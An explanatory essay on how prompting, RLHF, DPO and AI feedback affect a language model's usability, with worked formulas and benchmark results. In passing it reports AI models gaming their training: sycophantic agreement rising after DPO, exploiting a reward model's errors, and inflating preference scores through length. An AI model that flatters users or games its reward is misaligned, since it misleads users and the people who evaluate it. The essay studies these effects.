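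Lake and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of aligned models "is recoverable from base models without fine-tuning". Their experiment supports this in the sense that a base model can write replies like an aligned model's when given a strong enough hint, but only someone who already has the aligned model's answer can supply that hint. The researchers tested no base model larger than 7 billion parameters.

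### Newer base models

How well prompting works depends on the base model's pretraining. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compared replies from Qwen3 and Llama-3 base models. The Qwen3 models wrote orderly numbered lists and kept a consistent persona, while the Llama-3 models often repeated generic definitions or echoed the prompt.

*RIDE* (2025), which builds its restyled examples more systematically than URIAL does, reports that they let the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat its fine-tuned version on three datasets. With URIAL, Mistral-7B-v0.1 was already one of two base models that outscored their fine-tuned versions on the first turn of MT-Bench. Its fine-tuned version was relatively weak, scoring 7.31 on that turn, while the next release scored 8.06.

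Two comparisons from 2026 measured correct answers instead of conversation, and their results point in opposite directions. *Everything in Moderation* reports that Qwen3-8B, with no examples in the prompt, scored 43.0% on the reasoning test KOR-Bench as a base model and 63.8% after post-training. On cipher problems, the scores were 13.2% and 66.1%. Post-training may have improved the model's reasoning as well as its response to a bare question, so a better prompt might not close this gap.

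Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base models beat their fine-tuned versions on several tests. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the base version of Kimi-K2 solved 98.9% with no examples in the prompt, about 31 percentage points more than the fine-tuned version. On a test of clinical calculations, base models won in six of eight pairs. These results are weak evidence about usability, because a problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct, and the base models used a decoding method that starts each attempt with a different likely first token.

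Some of the gaps probably don't reflect differences in reasoning. The fine-tuned Kimi-K2 solved 95.8% of the GSM8K problems once its prompt included eight worked examples, so it could evidently do the maths. On another maths test, changing the automatic grader shrank Qwen3-14B's gap from 10.8 points to 0.8.

### What prompting costs

A developer can set up chat software to put URIAL in front of every message, so users don't have to write or see the prompt. Because the prompt is fixed, the software can process its 1,011 tokens once and reuse the stored result, which keeps the added computation fairly low. Retrieved examples change with each question, so the software has to process them every time. Any prompt also takes up context space that a long conversation or document might need.

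Writing a good prompt also takes skill or a lot of testing. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth URIAL example, scoring each on MT-Bench. The best one raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's first-turn score from 7.00 to 7.52, but lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.2% to 7.5%. Some choices matter less. When Lin and colleagues replaced all three of URIAL's examples with others in the same style, Mistral-7B's average score on their own test changed by only 0.01.

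Trivial details of a prompt can still affect a model's answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in slightly different layouts. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made a model switch from the right option to a wrong one. They measured sensitivity by how much such changes altered the influence of different word combinations on the model's answer. That influence can shift even when the answer stays the same. Base models were more sensitive than fine-tuned ones. Adding examples to the prompt made models considerably less sensitive, so a developer who removes examples to save tokens also makes the model more sensitive to layout.

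## How does preference training change what a model says?

A prompt improves a base model's replies only while the prompt is in the context window. Preference training changes the weights, so the kind of reply people prefer becomes more likely whenever someone asks a question. RLHF does this by training the model to produce replies that get a higher score, or *reward*, from the reward model.

### From rankings to a reward

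Ouyang and colleagues started from the model they had trained on demonstrations. It generated several responses to each prompt, and a rater ranked four to nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons between pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

The reward model started as a 6-billion-parameter fine-tuned model. Its last layer, which produces the token probabilities, was removed, and the network was then trained to output a single number for a prompt and a response. A 175-billion-parameter reward model, the size of GPT-3, would have needed far more compute to run, and its training could be unstable.

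Suppose a rater prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for the prompt $x$. If $r$ is the reward model's score, the loss for this pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their strengths:

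$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen by the rater. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about a 95% chance. If the gap is 3 and the rater chooses that response, the loss is only 0.05 and training barely changes the rewards. If the rater chooses the other one, the loss is 3.05 and training narrows the gap.

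These chances depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

Comparisons from the same ranking share responses. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset put each response in $K-1$ separate updates, one for each other response in its ranking, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all of a prompt's pairs together prevented the overfitting and took much less computation.

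In a cross-validation test, the reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The raters themselves agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same reward gap, this agreement rate would mean that each rater picked the stronger response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6. A perfect reward model would then predict about 84% of choices correctly, so both disagreement between raters and the models' own errors lowered the measured accuracy.

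### What comparisons add to demonstrations

A demonstration shows the model one good response to a prompt, but not which other responses would be nearly as good and which would be terrible. This matters most for requests with many good answers, such as writing a poem. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small language model, gives this as the reason for using preference training on open-ended writing. The model's developers also found that contrasting good and bad responses helps a model learn the limits in an instruction, such as a maximum length.

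Raters can also use comparisons to mark down the model's own mistakes. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between the fine-tuned model's own responses. If that model sometimes answers a question and then adds another question, a rater can rank the reply with the extra question below one without it. A person writing demonstrations would never make this mistake, so the demonstrations would contain no example of it.

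Judging is also usually easier than writing. Someone who can't write a sonnet may still be able to tell which of two is better, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But easy judgements can be superficial. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, warns that preference training is good at shaping taste but poor at shaping correctness.

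There is good evidence that the rejected response carries useful information. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a fully open family of models, reports an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on responses from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, lowered the average to 64.5. The researchers then paired the larger model's responses with worse ones from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B and trained the original model to prefer the better response in each pair, which raised its average to 72.9.

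Their explanation is that Qwen3-32B's responses were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from, so imitating them no longer helped, but the model could still learn from the difference between good and bad responses. The gains were mainly in maths and code, while the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2. No person compared these responses, and the model being trained wrote none of them. The experiment is therefore evidence that learning from contrast helps, but it did not test whether human judgement or correcting a model's own mistakes does.

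### Raising the reward under a penalty

Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT. The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is the *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the reference model's probabilities. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses, so each response in effect earns

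$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If training makes a response ten times as likely as it was in the reference model, the penalty at $\beta = 1$ is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 points of reward.

In each round, the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the software subtracts the penalty. The learning algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that did better than expected and lowers it for tokens in responses that did worse. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update. Ordinary gradient training doesn't work here because the software draws each token separately, and a small change in the weights doesn't change a token already drawn.

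A reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on. Without the penalty, a language model may move too far from that text and produce strange responses that score highly without being good. The penalty also preserves variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the single highest-scoring response every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

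### The best possible result

The objective has an exact solution, which is a probability distribution over responses:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$.

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange the formula to express the reward:

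$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Training can't change the first term, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $p_\theta = p^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the full algebra. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula in a different way and notes that it also holds when the reward comes from an automatic check.

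Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The odds between two responses change like this:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1 \mid x)}{p^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

In the earlier prompting example, adding the word "Answer:" multiplied the odds of a help page by 20. A reward gap of 3 at $\beta = 1$ also multiplies the odds of the better response by about 20, since $e^3 \approx 20$.

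### An example with three responses

Suppose a reference model responds to a question with more questions 60% of the time, a vague answer 38% of the time and a direct answer 2% of the time. The reward model scores these responses 0, 1 and 4, respectively.

At $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and $e^4 \approx 55$. Multiplying the old probabilities by these gives 0.60, 1.03 and 1.09, which add up to 2.72. Dividing each by the total gives the new probabilities. At $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers are 1, 7.4 and about 2,981.

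| Response | Reference model | Reward | Best result at β = 1 | Best result at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | 60% | 0 | 22% | 1% |
| Vague answer | 38% | 1 | 38% | 4% |
| Direct answer | 2% | 4 | 40% | 95% |

The best result at $\beta = 1$ still includes more questions 22% of the time because the penalty for always giving the direct answer is too large. A model that did so would score 4 points but incur a penalty of $\log(1/0.02)$, or 3.91, leaving 0.09. The unchanged reference model would do better, scoring 0.46 with no penalty. The mixture in the table scores 1.98 with a penalty of 0.98, for a total of 1.00. Halving $\beta$ halves the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which makes it worthwhile to give the direct answer almost every time.

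Preference training can turn a direct answer that the reference model gives once in fifty tries into the tuned model's usual response. The model does not have to learn to write that answer, because it already could. This fits Altman's suggestion that the capability may have been there before tuning.

Much rarer responses can also become likely if the reward gap is large enough or $\beta$ is small enough. A one-in-a-million response whose reward is about 14 points higher than every other response's would reach 50% at $\beta = 1$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ a gap of 1.4 points would be enough. But a response with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because any multiple of zero is zero.

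### How real training differs from the formula

Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces during training. A language model gives almost every response a nonzero probability, but a one-in-a-million response has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once in 100,000 samples. *What Broke & Why* describes a model whose search queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and there was nothing to reinforce. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and reinforcement learning began to work, with the reward unchanged.

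The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so it may not be able to match the ideal probabilities for every prompt. But sharing weights also means that training on one prompt can improve responses to others, including prompts no rater saw. It can even make a response to a particular prompt more likely before training has sampled that response for that prompt.

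The reward is only an estimate of what people want, and the exponential magnifies its errors. At $\beta = 0.5$, if the reward model scores a bad response 2 points too high, the odds of that response become about 55 times too high. Korbak and colleagues also note that the reward depends on who the raters are and what instructions they receive, so even an accurate reward model predicts the preferences of a particular group of people.

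Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. They call this common practice and report that training remained stable and did not over-optimise the reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also describes training runs without the penalty. Without it, the exact solution above no longer applies, and the optimal policy in theory gives only the highest-scoring responses.

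Real training usually stops long before that point, and other features of the algorithm limit how much each update can change the model. Much of the reward in these runs also came from tests or explicit criteria, which are probably harder to exploit than a learned score. But Olmo 3's training included general chat, where another language model graded the responses from 0 to 1.

### Direct preference optimization

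RLHF needs a separate reward model and has to generate new responses throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid both, called *direct preference optimization* (DPO). It uses the rearranged formula that expresses the reward in terms of probabilities. For two responses to the same prompt, the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel, leaving

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p^*(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

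In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the direct answer went from 2% to 40%, a factor of 20, and $\log 20$ is about 3. The vague answer stayed at 38%, a factor of 1, and $\log 1$ is 0. The difference of about 3 matches the gap between their rewards of 4 and 1. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities before and after training can therefore work out the reward gaps they imply.

DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of $p^*$:

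$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance of preferring either response is 50%. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. In tests on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO produced responses as good as or better than PPO's.

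DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory but can produce different models in practice. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it can't correct a fault that the model develops during training if none of the pairs contain it. Its loss also depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so training can lower the loss while making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. The lost probability may go to responses that nobody has judged.

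A model can also learn unintended habits from preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model showed sycophantic agreement, meaning it agreed with a user when it shouldn't have. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs that labelled a response from Qwen3-32B as better than one from Qwen3-0.6B, and another 125,000 that a GPT model had judged. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophancy than training on only the pairs labelled by model size. Labelling by model size reinforces any habit that is more common in the larger model, whether or not it is desirable.

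### Feedback from AI models

A language model can also make the comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model make the ones for harmlessness, guided by 16 written principles. Under one principle, the model chooses the less harmful response, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

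For each comparison, the software picked a principle at random and presented the conversation, the principle and two responses as a multiple-choice question. A base model usually answered it, with a few solved examples in its prompt, a format that base models handle well. The probabilities the model gave to "(A)" and "(B)" became the label. The researchers then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human ones, and used reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

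Using probabilities as labels worked much better than recording only the winner, and the Bradley-Terry formula suggests a reason. If the label is 100% for A, the reward model can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two responses' scores. If the label is 80% for A, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. When the judging model reasoned step by step before answering, it was nearly always close to certain, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This kept the target gap to at most about 0.4 and led to less extreme responses.

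An AI model also helped to write the demonstrations for the earlier SFT stage. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers and on responses to ordinary requests. This made good responses common enough at the start of reinforcement learning that less searching was needed to find them.

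Crowdworkers judged the resulting models to be less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness comparisons, and the new models almost never gave evasive replies. The comparison was somewhat unfair to human feedback, because the researchers told these judges to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply but had gathered the human training data under older instructions that probably rewarded evasion. Too much training made the new models harsh or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful requests. The formula would predict this overuse if the reward model slightly overvalued such phrases.

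People still wrote the principles and the sample judgements for this process. They also supplied every comparison about helpfulness, which is the part most closely related to usability.

### What developers use now

Recent recipes combine these methods in different ways. Olmo 3 uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In a test of the 7-billion-parameter version, DPO followed by reinforcement learning averaged 74.1 on the same kind of benchmarks, compared with 71.9 for reinforcement learning without DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another open recipe, puts DPO after reinforcement learning and ends with a stage that aligns the model with a charter. *Index SLM Technical Report* describes DPO on more than 100,000 pairs, some labelled by people and others built from the model's own responses using a reward model's scores.

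Index SLM's developers set $\beta$ to 0.1 and went through the data once. At the theoretical optimum for that setting, a 95% preference for one response multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. A single pass with small updates probably stops well short of this, so the optimum is a poor guide to how much training changes such a model.

RLHF also remains in use, but the reward model has changed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a *generative reward model*, a language model that generates text to evaluate responses instead of only outputting a score. It cites research finding that such models work better on unfamiliar responses than Bradley-Terry reward models, which makes their scores harder to exploit. NVIDIA trained its version partly on human preference data. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a generative reward model compares every pair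 of responses sampled for a prompt, and the reward includes a bonus for concise, good-quality answers because responses otherwise quickly get longer.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers no longer use conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check automatically. Instead, the model being trained grades responses using written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. The developers say that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations. Because the same model answers and grades, a blind spot in its judgement could affect both its answers and their grades.

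Preference training may also affect a released model indirectly, through another model it learns from. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained specialist "teacher" models, including one for alignment that used RLHF. The final Super model then wrote its own responses, and training moved its probability for each token towards the relevant teacher's. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of this training and 30% in the second, which focused on chat quality and visual tasks.

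According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who focus mainly on maths, code or agents often skip preference training and go straight from a fine-tuned model to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. These checks can determine whether a program passes its tests, but usually not whether the accompanying explanation makes sense to the person who asked.

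## How much does preference training improve usability?

In theory, preference training can turn a good answer that a model rarely gives into its usual one. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well this works on real requests when they trained InstructGPT. They compared four versions of GPT-3: the base model, the base model with a carefully chosen prompt, a version trained on demonstrations, and a version trained on demonstrations and then on preferences.

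### The InstructGPT experiment

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test had checked how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they ranked responses as the researchers did. The contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the responses and later judged the finished models. The training prompts came from two sources:

| Stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | What the contractors added |
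|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A good response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote most of the demonstration prompts because GPT-3's customers seldom typed plain instructions. They more often gave the base model the beginning of a document, such as an essay outline that stops partway. Once OpenAI had trained an early version on demonstrations, people could try it in the Playground, a web page for testing models, and OpenAI took most of the later prompts from their requests.

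The researchers split the data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. To give GPT-3 a fair chance, two of them each spent an hour looking for examples that would put it into an "instruction-following" mode, and they used the reward model's scores to choose the prompt.

Raters liked plain GPT-3's responses least. Prompting improved them, training on demonstrations improved them more, and adding preference training gave the best results. At 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's response to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model almost certainly knew less, so its advantage must have come mainly from giving people what they had asked for.

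OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 responds with four more requests, much as it did with the frog story, while InstructGPT gives a short explanation.

The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were much the same. InstructGPT also attempted the wrong task less often and more often obeyed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs.

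This training took little computing power compared with pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer performing $10^{15}$ operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 (about 0.13% as much) and training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took 60 (about 1.6%). These figures leave out the contractors' considerable work, which included rankings containing somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons.

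### What preferences added to demonstrations

The 85% figure combines the effects of training on demonstrations and on preferences. InstructGPT won 73.4% of direct comparisons with the version trained only on demonstrations, so preference training added a lot.

The Bradley-Terry model can be used to estimate roughly how much preferences and demonstrations each contribute. The 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.73 in strength, and the 73.4% win rate over the demonstration model to a gap of 1.01. If the gaps add up, preferences account for a little under three-fifths of the improvement over plain GPT-3, and demonstrations for the rest. This split is only approximate, because the same calculation ranks prompted GPT-3 slightly above the demonstration model, while Ouyang and colleagues report the opposite order.

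On other measures, the two kinds of training had quite different effects. The raters checked for invented content in "closed" tasks, such as summarising, where the response should use only information from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 invented content 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives a slightly lower figure for InstructGPT and adds the demonstration model, with results combined across model sizes:

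| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content in closed tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA score, out of 100 | 22.4 | 20.6 | 41.3 |

Training on demonstrations produced the whole reduction in invented content, and preference training then reversed part of it. One possible reason is that the model trained on demonstrations learned to write short responses, which leave less room to make things up. Half of the demonstrations that contractors wrote for their own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. In a separate test of toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this model was writing very short responses.

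Demonstrations also produced about three-quarters of the improvement in suitability for a customer assistant, but they didn't improve the TruthfulQA score, which doubled only with preference training. A model that raters prefer overall can still be worse in a way that matters to the person using it, here by summarizing a text with details that weren't in it.

### Training on what people actually ask

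InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations covered the kinds of things people wanted. To see how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of standard language-processing tasks written as instructions. Each version trained on about a million examples, but the FLAN version won only 29.8% of comparisons with the model trained on the demonstrations, and the T0 version won only 26.8%.

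The researchers suggest that the tasks in public collections differed too much from what customers asked for. These collections favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customer requests. About 57% of requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The collections were also less varied than real requests.

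Ettinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They fine-tuned it on a basic mixture of 100,000 examples, then tried adding different kinds of data:

| Training data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mixture | 5.8 | 61.7 | 29.5 |
| With FLAN | 5.8 | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| With precise instructions | 5.5 | 74.1 | 24.7 |
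| With WildChat | 19.2 | 59.7 | 30.7 |

WildChat is a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. Training on it more than tripled the score on AlpacaEval but made little difference to the other two scores. AlpacaEval's requests resemble those people typed into a public demo. Training on FLAN improved reasoning but not the AlpacaEval score. Part of WildChat's advantage may come from its answers, since OpenAI's models wrote them and another OpenAI model judges AlpacaEval. Even so, a few thousand requests like the ones users will make are more useful for this kind of training than a million exercises.

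### The stages of newer models

Ettinger and colleagues tested the Instruct versions of Olmo 3, a recent model, after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. These versions answer without a long reasoning trace. IFEval and IFBench both test how well a model follows precise instructions. The developers used IFEval while building the model and held back IFBench. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length by a method described below.

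| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| 32B, IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| 32B, AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 7B, IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| 7B, IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| 7B, AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

Preference training (DPO) hardly changed IFEval scores and raised IFBench scores by 6.6 points in the larger model and 1.9 in the smaller one. Its biggest effect was on AlpacaEval, where both models gained more than 20 points. Reinforcement learning then improved instruction following further but lowered AlpacaEval scores somewhat. SFT had used more than two million prompts, so these models already followed instructions fairly well before preference training.

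The AlpacaEval gains may somewhat overstate the improvement, because GPT-4.1 judged many of the DPO pairs and AlpacaEval's judge is a related model that may favor similar responses.

The table also omits earlier training that helped make Olmo usable. *How2Everything* (2026) scores models on how-to instructions at different points in training. OLMo 2 7B scored 10.4 at the end of ordinary pretraining and 22.3 after mid-training, before any post-training. For the 1B version, mid-training raised the score from 1.6 to 6.4, and post-training lowered it slightly to 6.0.

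In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), human assessors favoured a model trained on carefully selected demonstrations and preferences over a baseline without them, by 45.8% to 12.7%. Training on the demonstrations alone also produced a large improvement. When assessors compared the two trained models directly, the one with preference training did better, but the difference across 448 judgements was too small to rule out chance.

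*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and six days to turn it into an assistant. The base model's end-of-turn token was untrained, so the model never ended its answers, and every agent had to train it to stop. Visitors to a conference and a website then asked questions and voted for the better of two unnamed models' answers.

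All ten agents used SFT, and six went on to preference training. Adjusted for answer length and formatting, the average rating was 1,024 for the six models with preference training and 940 for the other four. A model rated 84 points above another would be expected to win about 62% of votes between them. The agents also differed in skill and chose different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

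The agents then received the votes on their own models and had three more days to improve them. Nine agents used preference training. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's own assistant in the adjusted ratings. The median gain was 28 points, enough to raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to about 54%. These gains were unrelated to changes in benchmark scores.

### What a win rate measures

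A high win rate doesn't show that a model's responses are good enough to use, because the other model may be terrible. Some studies partly address this by letting people reject both responses. Assessors in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* rejected both in 18.8% of the comparisons between the baseline and the model with both kinds of training. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, 10% of the accepted votes were for "both are bad".

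Raters also disagree with one another. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Random disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%, so it can't explain InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 and may have made that lead look smaller. A second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, these raters came from the same agencies as the first group, and averaging over raters doesn't remove a preference that most of them share.

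None of these raters had written the prompts they were judging. They didn't know what the customer needed the answer for, so they had to guess what would have helped. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the customer may have wanted something else. Public voting sites mostly avoid this problem because the person who asks the question also votes. But people usually vote as soon as they have read the answers, before trying a recipe or running code.

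Ettinger and colleagues used what they call a "vibe test", as well as scores, to choose their final model. They applied reinforcement learning to two versions from the DPO stage, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. They then considered test scores, response length and another vibe test when choosing which version to release.

### Length and polish

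Raters may reward an answer for looking thorough. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily this can distort an AI judge's results. They compared a version of GPT-4 with itself, for which the win rate is 50% by definition. When they told one copy to be as concise as possible while including all necessary information, its win rate fell to 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%.

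To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model to the judge's decisions. In simplified form, the chance that model $m$ beats the reference model $b$ on request $x$ is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(q_m - q_b + \phi\, L + d_x\big)$$

where $q_m - q_b$ is the difference in quality between the models, $L$ measures the difference in length between the two responses, and $d_x$ allows for some requests suiting one model better than the other. The number $\phi$ shows how strongly length affects the judge. Setting $L$ to zero gives an estimate of what the win rate would have been with responses of equal length. For the GPT-4 copies, this reduced the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The concise copy still lost more often than it won, perhaps because it had left out something useful.

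The adjustment also raised the scores' rank correlation with rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that dropped furthest in the adjusted ranking were open models trained with RLHF. This suggests that preference training had raised their win rates partly by making their responses longer.

People also tend to prefer longer answers. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. NVIDIA's assistant scored 1,182 and the best agent-trained model 1,161, but after an adjustment for style their scores were nearly equal, at 1,094 and 1,095.

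Formatting and vocabulary are also associated with which answers people prefer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous models. With the other measured features held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The same difference in vocabulary variety was associated with 17% higher odds, and in length with 8%. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds means winning about 53% of the time, so each effect is small, but a model that writes in the favoured style benefits in every comparison. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

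Adjusted rankings are not necessarily more accurate, though, because a longer answer may be more complete and bold text may make an answer easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that their adjusted rankings measured capability better, and they recommend publishing both the original and adjusted rankings.

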